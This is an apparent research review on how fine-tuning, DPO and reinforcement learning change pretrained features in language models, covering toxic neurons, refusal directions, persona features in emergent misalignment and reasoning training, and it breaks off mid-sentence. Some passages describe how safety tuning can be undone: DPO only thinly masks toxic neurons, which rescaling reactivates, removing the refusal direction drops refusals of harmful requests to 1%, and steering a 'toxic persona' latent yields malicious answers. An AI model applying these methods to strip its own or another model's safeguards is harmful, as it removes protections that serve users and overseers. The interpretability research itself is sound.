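The gradient ∇f(ξ; θ₀) has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the output on ξ changes as that weight moves. It depends only on the input and the pretrained network, so fine-tuning doesn't change it. Fine-tuning changes only the displacement θ − θ₀, and the output is linear in that displacement. This amounts to fitting a linear readout on a very long, fixed list of features, which are the entries of the gradient.

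Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied when this description is accurate. It requires the expansion to hold and the gradients to stay nearly constant throughout training. A training step on example ξ′ then changes the output on any other input ξ by

Δf(ξ) ≈ −η χ ∇f(ξ; θ₀) · ∇f(ξ′; θ₀)

where η is the learning rate and χ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on ξ′. An example about one film changes the answer about another to the extent that their gradients point the same way. Since pretraining fixed those gradients, fine-tuning cannot teach the network a new sense of which inputs are alike.

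The paper proves that very wide networks behave like this if a prompt turns the new task into something that pretraining already taught. For example, a model that fills in missing words can classify a film review by choosing between "great" and "terrible" to complete "It was ...". A good enough pretrained model already tends to choose correctly, so χ is small and the weights hardly need to change.

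Malladi and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-base, a small model of that kind, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. A classifier built only from the pretrained gradients came close to full fine-tuning on 12 of the tasks, and on eight of them fine-tuning consistently met both conditions. On film reviews with 16 examples per label, fine-tuning scored 89.0% and the gradient-based classifier 88.3%. The gap was much larger for sorting questions by type (80.3% against 56.0%), where the prompt was only a colon and gave little information about the task. The criteria were lenient, since the linear expansion passed if it recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The tasks are also tiny compared with chat training on billions of tokens, so the experiments support the mechanism but don't show that chat models stay within its limits.

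Fixed gradients also don't guarantee fixed features in the sense of directions in the activations. Take the invented network in which the logit of "Wait" is w × a, and let a = u · x, where x is the activation vector from the layer below and u holds the feature's input weights. A small training step changes the logit by

Δ(wa) ≈ a Δw + w (Δu · x)

The first term is rerouting and the second is rewriting, and the linearised view allows both. Their relative size depends on how strong the readout already is. Plain gradient descent makes Δw proportional to a and Δu proportional to wx, so the ratio of the two terms is a² to w²‖x‖². If a and ‖x‖ are both 1 and the pretrained readout is w = 0.1, 99% of the step's effect comes from changing the readout. With w = 3, 90% comes from changing the feature. A feature that pretraining built but hardly used is therefore more likely to be rerouted at first,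 because the training signal reaches it only through its weak readout. Adam, a common optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, reduces this imbalance.

### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a two-layer linear network with output vᵀBx, where B holds the pretrained features and v is a new output layer. Linear probing trains only v, while fine-tuning trains both v and B. Fine-tuning changes B only along directions that occur in the training inputs. For inputs perpendicular to all of these directions, the features stay unchanged, but v has changed to fit the features that fine-tuning altered.

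A small example shows how fine-tuning can damage a pretrained feature. Suppose there is one feature, B = (1, 1), and the correct output is 2(x₁ + x₂), so the pretrained feature is perfect and the right head is v = 2. In every training example, x₂ = 0. Linear probing gives v = 2, which is correct for all inputs. Fine-tuning from v = 0 increases both v and the first entry of B, b₁, until their product is 2. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The second entry of B stays at 1, so on the input (0, 1) the network outputs 1.25 instead of 2, although its training error is zero.

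The general theorem gives a lower limit on the error for inputs outside the training data:

√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

Here σ measures how much the new inputs vary in their least variable direction, θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data, k is the number of features, w\* is the true input-output map, and ε limits the error in the pretrained features. The most important term is φ, which measures how far the starting head is from the right one. The limit holds at every moment of training, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. Fitting the head before fine-tuning everything helps by making φ small. In the example, v would then start at 2, so the loss would be zero and fine-tuning would change nothing.

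Kumar and colleagues confirmed the pattern on image classifiers. Fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on familiar kinds of image (85.1% against 82.9%) but less accurate on unfamiliar ones (59.3% against 66.2%). Doing both in sequence was more accurate than either alone, at 85.7% on familiar images and 68.9% on unfamiliar ones. In one dataset, though, fine-tuning moved the features of unfamiliar images almost as far as those of familiar ones (an average distance of 0.0167 against 0.0188), whereas the linear theory predicts no movement in the missing directions.

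Post-training a language model normally keeps the pretrained output matrix, which already produces sensible text, rather than adding a random head. This weakens the conditions for distortion. It also suggests that the two theories fit together, with features distorted least when the existing readout already gives nearly the right output. If so, post-training should rewrite features more when it teaches behaviour that the base model rarely shows, such as refusing a request, than when it draws on facts the model can already state.

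### Wrappers and circuits, 2023–2024

The first detailed experiments used networks small enough for researchers to know what pretraining had taught them. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built some networks with Tracr, which compiles a short program directly into a transformer's weights, and trained others on strings from a formal grammar. In the main task, a network first learned to count letters, mostly *a*, and then learned to count *b* during fine-tuning. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the network could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

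When *b* had been rare in pretraining, the networks took this shortcut. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. The old ability computes f(x), and fine-tuning adds a thin function g on top to give g(f(x)). They found three signs of it. In networks fine-tuned with a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count *a* and damaged the new ability. A linear probe could still read the number of *a*s from the tuned network's activations. The network also relearned its old task quickly when they trained it on that task again, which they call reverse fine-tuning. Relearning took 100 to 1,000 steps if *b* had been common in pretraining and about 3,000 if *b* had been rare, while a comparison network that had started out counting the other letter needed 4,500 steps and a larger learning rate.

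They repeated the test on small language models that write children's stories, fine-tuning the models to avoid plot twists. After one version of this tuning, 12% of stories still had a twist. Thirty steps of reverse fine-tuning raised that to 56%. A model pretrained on stories without twists also started at 12% but reached only 31%.

The wrapper is the purest case of rerouting, but the counting experiment made it more likely by planting a shortcut. When *b* was rare in pretraining and the fine-tuning learning rate was one-tenth of the pretraining rate, instead of one-hundredth, the probe for the old count did worse. In the compiled networks, the larger rate changed where the network attended, provided the shortcut was absent. Fast relearning is also indirect evidence, since it shows that the weights are close to ones that would support the old ability, but not that each feature is intact.

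Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied the question in a full-sized language model, Llama-7B. They gave it descriptions of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q", and asked what one box contained. To find the attention heads responsible for the answer, they replaced the signals along particular paths with signals from a scrambled version of the text and checked whether the right answer became less likely. The resulting circuit had 72 heads in four groups. The first two groups gather information about where the queried box appeared in the text. The third carries that position, rather than the name of the box or the object, to the end of the prompt, and the fourth uses it to find the object.

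The same 72 heads, with every other head replaced by its average output, also did most of the work in three models tuned from Llama-7B:

| Model | Tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with a restricted weight update | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

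Conversation training left both the circuit and its accuracy almost unchanged. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points, but the original heads account for only 6 or 7 of those points. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in the arithmetic models from scratch, they found 175 heads, including most of the original ones. They also found that copying activations from the tuned models into Llama-7B improved its answers, and concluded that the tuned models carry better information about position. So "the same circuit" here means that the same heads do the same job, although the signals they pass along changed and other heads now contribute.

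### How preference tuning suppressed toxic text

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied preference tuning rather than the training on examples that Jain and Prakash studied. They used DPO to tune GPT2-medium on about 24,000 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Each MLP layer in a transformer outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors, Σ mᵢvᵢ. The weight is mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ), where x is the residual stream, kᵢ is a vector that determines when neuron i is active, and σ is a nonlinear function. The paper identified the 128 vectors vᵢ that pointed most strongly in a toxic direction, many of which made insults and swear words more likely.

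DPO cut the average toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed these vectors. Every set of weights in the network kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Tiny adjustments in many earlier neurons added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from the regions where the toxic neurons are active. Most of these adjustments pointed the opposite way from the offset, but they still contributed to it because a mostly inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative output, which reverses the direction of what it adds.

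To check that the toxic neurons still worked, Lee and colleagues multiplied the kᵢ vectors of seven of them by ten, so that these neurons would activate more easily. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and the model was no worse at predicting text in general. They suspect that DPO spreads its changes so thinly because it penalises moving away from the original model. The fine-tuning that produced Jain's localised wrappers had no such penalty.

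*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a later re-analysis that Lee co-authored, found this account incomplete. The researchers set only the toxic neurons in four pretrained models to their average activations after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons explained the drop in toxicity, this should have reproduced most of it. Doing this for the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of the drop in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2% in Gemma-2-2B.

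The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the model away from toxicity, and the others moved it towards toxicity. Some of the helpful neurons wrote toxic directions and became less active, while others wrote opposing directions and became more active. Setting all the helpful neurons to their post-DPO values matched or exceeded DPO's effect in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close in the other two models. This test slightly overstates how well the shifts explain DPO's effect, because it leaves out every neuron that DPO moved towards toxicity. Still, the re-analysis shows that switching off a few toxic neurons is a small part of what DPO does. Yang and colleagues don't dispute that the toxic vectors survive, and they describe the harmful abilities as "merely thinly masked".

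### Knowledge and refusal in chat models

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared several behaviours in base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. To locate factual knowledge, they ran a false statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a true statement about Paris. An activation carried relevant knowledge if replacing it shifted the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". In the Llama models, maps of these effects across layers and tokens correlated at 0.98 or more between the base and post-trained versions. The comparison set the weaker half of all effects to zero, so it could reveal little about minor changes.

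Activations copied from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but activations copied the other way often failed. The post-trained model can therefore still use the old representations of facts, but it has also developed new ones that the base model cannot use. The direction that separates true from false statements transferred well in both probing and steering.

Refusal was different. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model by subtracting its average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They tried each direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, either removing it while the model read harmful requests or adding it for harmless ones:

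| Direction taken from | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| A supervised fine-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base direction was nearly useless in the instruct model. It worked better in the supervised model, where it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%, though removing it had no effect on refusals of harmful ones. Other developers had trained the supervised model separately from the same base, so it was not an earlier stage of the instruct model. The two post-training runs therefore produced refusal directions similar enough for one model's direction to work in the other. Either both runs built on something in the base model that the base direction fails to capture, or similar training data led to similar directions.

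The poor transfer may also reflect how the base model's direction was computed. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so the difference between its two averages may mostly represent harmful subject matter rather than refusal. If so, the method compared two different features instead of one feature before and after fine-tuning. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the instruct model's direction caused refusals in the base model, so the base model could already turn this direction into a refusal but rarely activated it. This fits Galichin and colleagues' finding that Gemma's chat version separates harmful from harmless requests using latents that the base model doesn't use for this.

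### Personas in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, is a case of a pretrained feature taking on a new role. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law or car repair, and after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains no malicious text, so the researchers suspected that training was drawing on something the model already had.

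To look for it, they trained a sparse autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data and applied it to the chat model before and after the harmful fine-tuning. Out of 2.1 million latents, they selected the 1,000 whose activation had increased most on 44 test questions and steered the model with each one. Ten strongly affected misalignment, most of all a "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

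As in Kassem and colleagues' steering experiment, the mechanism for bad behaviour already existed, and fine-tuning made the latent active on ordinary questions. After training on insecure code, about 200 harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open models. Harmful tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering aligned models with single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. It is therefore plausible that the features come from pretraining, though proving this would require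 training a model without such stories.

Blocking a feature during training can show whether the training depends on it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, did this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find the feature, Nadaf gave the model identical answers after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the same speaker as careful, so the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. The resulting sets of directions overlapped strongly across four unrelated topics. Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

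The blocked model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour it was being taught, so the experiment can't show that these directions cause such behaviour to spread. Like the OpenAI study, it began with a model that had already been through post-training, which might have shaped the persona directions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the further question of whether harmful tuning can make one persona more prominent without damaging the model's ability to keep personas apart. It proposes adding a training objective that holds the model's answers in various personas constant, then checking whether the assistant still turns harmful.

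### Is alignment superficial?

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues got good conversational behaviour from a large Llama model with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which style or format to use with people. Yang and colleagues cite other findings that fit this hypothesis. In one, alignment mainly changed the first few tokens of a response, and in another, removing a carefully chosen 3% of the weights undid a model's safety training.

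"Superficial" is vague, and the best current attempt to make it testable is *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. It measures how long a program has to be to bring a pretrained model up to a given score on a task. If a short program is enough, the model already contained most of what the task requires. The paper found that adapting a model often takes very little information.

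This is good evidence about where abilities come from, but it can't distinguish rerouting from rewriting, because "set w to 3" and "make a respond to long steps" are both short instructions in the invented network. Prakash's results more directly challenge a strong version of the hypothesis, because arithmetic training improved the ability to track objects in boxes, which has nothing to do with style. A defender could reply that arithmetic training isn't alignment, and that Vicuna's conversation training left the same ability almost unchanged. The new representations of facts that Du and colleagues found are harder to dismiss, since they arose in ordinary chat models. Even so, a new representation of an old fact adds no knowledge, so the hypothesis can be right about what a model knows and still wrong about whether its features stay the same.

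### Which changes were rerouting and which were rewriting?

The answer depends partly on which feature one has in mind, because in a deep network one feature's readout is part of the next feature's input. DPO left the effect of each toxic neuron alone but made the same prompts activate it less. For the toxic neuron, that is a mild form of rewriting. For the earlier features that used to activate it, it is rerouting. Sorted by the feature that each study was about, the cases look like this:

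| Case | What stayed | What changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters, small learning rate | The old count | A thin step added after it | Rerouting |
| Tracking objects, arithmetic training | The original heads and their jobs | Better position signals, about 100 more heads | Both |
| Toxic neurons, DPO | Their effect on the output | How strongly the same prompts activate them | Mild rewriting |
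| Factual knowledge, chat training | Its location, and the use of old representations | Additional representations | Some new features |
| Refusal, chat training | The ability to turn the direction into a refusal | What activates it, and possibly the direction | Probably rewriting |
| Personas, harmful tuning | Their effect on the output | They respond to ordinary questions | Rewriting |

In the last two cases, and for the toxic neurons, the path from feature to behaviour survived and training changed the path leading into the feature. The pattern was reversed for the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found, which was already present in the base model but had no effect on backtracking there. The features were already there in both patterns, so their presence in the base model doesn't show which one occurred.

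The three cases also differ in how much the inputs that activate the feature changed. The toxic neurons became less active, but a less active neuron can still detect the same thing, and there is no sign that these neurons now respond to anything other than toxic contexts. The persona latent became active on questions about money or boredom that involve no villain, so it either detects something new or is now active by mistake.

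## Does reasoning training build new features or reuse old ones?

Reasoning models write long solutions before they answer, checking their steps and abandoning approaches that fail. Base models seldom do this unprompted, so reasoning training is a harder test of the idea that post-training reuses old features than training in tone or format is. Developers make reasoning models either by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers or by distillation, which here means fine-tuning a model on solutions written by a stronger reasoning model. The two methods seem to change a network's internals by different amounts.

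### A direction that precedes backtracking

In their backtracking experiment, Ward and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it. They had the reasoning model work on 300 problems and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences in which it backtracked. They then ran these transcripts through both models. For each model, they took the average activation shortly before a backtrack and subtracted the average at comparable positions across all the transcripts. The resulting vector worked best when taken from around layer 10 of 32 and 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, usually near the start of the previous sentence.

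This gave one vector per model, and they added each vector to both models' activations as the models generated text. In the reasoning model, the base model's vector increased the share of words like "wait" and "hmm" about as much as the reasoning model's own vector did. In the base model, neither vector produced backtracking. Five controls had less effect on the reasoning model: adding the average activation, adding random noise, scaling up the existing activations, and adding vectors for deduction and for setting up the problem. Noise did make "Wait" somewhat more common, so backtracking may partly be a response to any disturbance.

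The two vectors have a cosine of about 0.74, which Ward and colleagues take as a sign that both capture the same representation. But the part of the reasoning model's vector that is perpendicular to the base model's is 67% as long as the whole vector. Some of this could be noise in the averages, and some could be a real change of direction. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out some rewriting of the representation alongside the rerouting.

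The direction is also a poor detector of backtracking. It is active across most of the reasoning text, including where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Steering works only at moderate strengths, not small ones, so the direction may be one of several signals that the model combines. Ward and colleagues studied a single reasoning model and describe the result as an existence proof. They measured backtracking by counting keywords, which is imprecise. They judged that about 83% of the flagged sentences were real backtracking, but a base model that reconsidered without writing "wait" or "hmm" would score zero.

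DeepSeek fine-tuned this reasoning model on text from R1, a larger DeepSeek model, and did not apply reinforcement learning to it directly. If training strengthened the direction's readout, it did so because that helped the model predict R1's next token, not because going back had earned the model a reward. This difference matters for what the direction represents, and it means the experiment can't show what reinforcement learning does to features.

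### The same data, two kinds of training

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. The only signal in reinforcement learning was whether the final answer was right, while in supervised fine-tuning the models imitated correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B. Both methods improved mathematics performance, but their effects on other tasks differed. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Qwen3-4B scored 78.5% before this training, 89.5% after reinforcement learning and 51.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

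They then trained crosscoders on the middle layer of each tuned model and its base. After either kind of training, the two models shared most features. But after supervised fine-tuning, many features were nearly exclusive to the tuned model, and a smaller but noticeable number were nearly exclusive to the base. Reinforcement learning produced few of either kind. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once showed the same pattern, as did a repeat with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

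The timing also differed. With supervised fine-tuning, the 50 most model-specific features appeared early and mostly stayed the same, while with reinforcement learning the top 50 changed almost completely between checkpoints until near the end. The reinforcement learning result is less certain because each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and Shi and colleagues warn that separately trained crosscoders may learn different features. Small errors can also reshuffle the top 50 when few features are really specific to a model.

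The crosscoder artefact could affect the main result, because these crosscoders used the L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues found to create false exclusives. A feature counts here as strongly specific to the tuned model if its score exceeds 0.8, which means that its base direction is less than a quarter as long as its tuned one. Training that changes the strengths of many features will produce more false exclusives, so the artefact probably inflates the count more for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning. It is unlikely to explain the whole contrast, because both comparisons used the same penalty, but the actual number of new features could be far smaller than the measured counts.

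A simpler confound is the learning rate, which was fifty times higher for supervised fine-tuning (5 × 10⁻⁵) than for reinforcement learning (10⁻⁶). The experiment held the problems constant, but not the size of the training steps or the source of the solutions.

### The "generalization" features

Training on mathematics alone had improved answers to questions about science and common sense, and Shi and colleagues looked for the features responsible. For each of five question sets, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right. They selected the features whose activation at the last token had risen most, and kept those that appeared on all five lists. This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. They then set these features to zero in the trained model, or to a fixed high value in the base model. The table gives the change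 in accuracy, in percentage points, on the selected questions:

| Intervention | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | HeadQA | SciQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 50 features, trained Qwen3-4B | −46.2 | −43.9 | −21.2 | −14.0 | −33.3 |
| Remove 16 features, trained Qwen2.5-7B | −21.9 | −24.4 | −23.8 | −44.4 | −20.0 |
| Amplify 50 features, base Qwen3-4B | +36.3 | +36.0 | +21.2 | +38.0 | +33.3 |
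| Amplify 16 features, base Qwen2.5-7B | +12.5 | +24.4 | +14.3 | +55.6 | +40.0 |

The features also affected scores on two question sets that were not used to select them. On LogiQA's logic questions, removing the features lowered scores by about 24 points in both models, and amplifying them raised scores by 23 to 24.

These figures are less impressive than they look. The questions were selected so that the trained model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%, so any disturbance can only lower the trained model's score and raise the base model's. If the base model picks a wrong answer to a four-option question, switching it to another option at random would correct it a third of the time. About half of the gains in the table are no larger than random switching could produce. PIQA, the other unseen set, has only two options per question, so every switch by the base model is a correction.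 Shi and colleagues report no control with random features, which would have shown how much of the effect is specific to the features they chose.

The function of these features is also unclear. The base Qwen3-4B scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about what guessing gives with five options. A model this capable can probably identify many of the correct answers but fails to give them in the form the test requires. The 50 features may therefore help the model select an option rather than reason, although this wouldn't explain improvements on test sets where the base model already scored well. Either way, the base model's later layers could already use these features, and training made the features more active.

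The results for supervised fine-tuning are compatible with those of Ward and colleagues, who found an old direction at work in a model trained by that method. Most features were shared in the supervised models too. Ward's team also searched for a direction present in the base model, so their method could not count the features that training had added. Supervised fine-tuning may well connect old features to new behaviour while also adding many new ones.

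### Steering base models to reason

If reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, then a base model should reason well once something else triggers those abilities at the right times. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this on nine pairs of models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They trained a very small sparse autoencoder on a reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence, to sort that model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They then trained a vector for each kind of step. Adding this vector to the base model's activations made the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token.

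The result is a hybrid in which the base model writes the text. Whenever the two models disagree about the next token, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activations and picks a kind of step, and the matching vector steers the base model. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, shows the contrast:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Share of gap closed |
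|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation of R1 | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation of R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for those trained by imitation. In the reinforcement learning group, the vectors steered only 5–12% of tokens. With random vectors, the two hybrids tested performed worse than their base models. Choosing the kind of step at random cut the share of the gap closed from about 77% to 20–28%.

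The three 32B models in the table share a base model, so size does not explain their differences. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that imitation forces a student to learn steps that its base model lacks, but they acknowledge that their vectors might be bad at capturing what imitation changes. The hybrid also uses the finished reasoning model at every token, and training fitted the vectors to that model's choices. A success therefore shows that the base model can carry out the steps, but not that it contained these exact vectors as features.

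Steering the base model of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model Ward and colleagues studied, recovered almost nothing. This agrees with their finding that no steering they tried made the base model backtrack. That base model had a relevant direction but lacked the readout that turns it into behaviour. In the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the base model could already turn the vectors into behaviour, and training taught it when to do so. As with the toxic neurons under DPO, this counts as rewriting for the feature that starts a check and as rerouting for the earlier features that now trigger it.

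### Why reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model

Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning that a model learns from responses it has just written. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that this keeps the model near its starting point. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in wording A 30% of the time, correctly in wording B 10% of the time, and wrongly 60% of the time. Rewarding correct answers leaves A three times as likely as B, so the model ends up at 75% A and 25% B. Its KL divergence from the original is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. Training on demonstrations that all use B would move the model to 100% B, a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30.

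The first outcome is the smallest change that removes every wrong answer. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, converges on this solution. The proof assumes that if a model can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them, which isn't generally true of neural networks.

Their experiments support the idea. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, with no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered them for the same gain on the new task. They then compared four methods that differed in whether the model learned from its own responses and whether it learned from wrong answers. Only the first difference affected forgetting. Supervised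 fine-tuning on text from a model already trained by reinforcement learning caused as little forgetting as reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributed the advantage to on-policy data, and found that supervised fine-tuning causes much less forgetting if the model generates fresh training data at every epoch. Data from the initial model alone was not enough.

This suggests that the contrast in the crosscoder results may come more from the origin of the text than from the training algorithm, since Shi and colleagues had their supervised models imitate a different model. Supervised fine-tuning on the reinforcement-learning model's own solutions, at a matched learning rate, would separate the two effects.

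Keeping a model's outputs close to the original's doesn't guarantee that its features stay the same. In a small image classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in activations accounted for only 52–55%.

### What pass@k measures

The dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities depends largely on pass@k, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving a problem within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

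In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves each on 5% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first on 60% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts (k) | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 50% |

The trained model is six times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts. In this example, training made the model produce one solution more reliably but lose the other.

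In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found such crossings in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics test, a 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base model also gave fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems. Yue's team concluded that the base model sets the limit for current reinforcement learning, but that distillation from a stronger model can exceed it.

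Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, because a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25, so guessing does not explain their result.

Using pass@k to settle the larger question has two problems. First, it can't distinguish an absent ability from a very rare one. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem on each attempt still has only a 0.1% chance of solving it in 1,024 attempts. Second, training can make a solution common even if the base model would practically never produce it. If a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.1, it will produce the whole solution once in ten billion attempts. If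 practice on shorter problems raises that probability to 0.9 per step, the model will succeed 35% of the time, even though training never rewarded a ten-step solution.

### Composing old skills

Several experiments test whether reinforcement learning can build long solutions out of short ones in this way. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model individual functions that transform strings of letters. Reinforcement learning on simple combinations of these functions then let the model handle unseen combinations, including longer ones. Next-token training on the same data did not produce this ability. In a post about the work, they add that the pessimistic pass@k results hold only for tasks where the base model already does well, which leaves little for training to add.

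The training problems have to require the model to combine skills. Practising the functions separately made the model better at each one but did not teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) is consistent with this result. Its models mastered two mathematical skills through reinforcement learning but usually failed on problems that needed both, which their training had deliberately left out. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4B model trained on problems made by chaining two others together reached 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a number game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Training generalised to arrangements of operations that the model had not practised, although some lopsided arrangements remained difficult.

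*Select and Improve* (2026) is in tension with Yuan's result. It applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five problems, and this helped only if earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains. This may be because the model almost never finished a chain correctly without those examples. Group-based reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same problem, so if every attempt fails, the model has nothing to learn from.

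Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the closest look at how new procedures emerge, in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small transformer on an artificial grammar whose rules replace one symbol with a string, or a string with its symbol. They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right final symbol. The harder problems needed more single steps than the output limit allowed, so the model could solve them only by finding shortcuts. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

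The researchers knew every rule, so they could check each step the model wrote. The model first got better at single steps. From about iteration 5,000, it increasingly merged several steps into one valid shortcut. For example, if the grammar turns "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model might turn "bae" straight into "a". By about iteration 12,500, these merged steps outnumbered single steps.

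Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this by how the two methods treat failures. In a group of G attempts with n successes, let k⁺ be the number of successes that contain some shortcut and k⁻ the number of failures that do. Reinforcement learning changes the shortcut's probability roughly in proportion to

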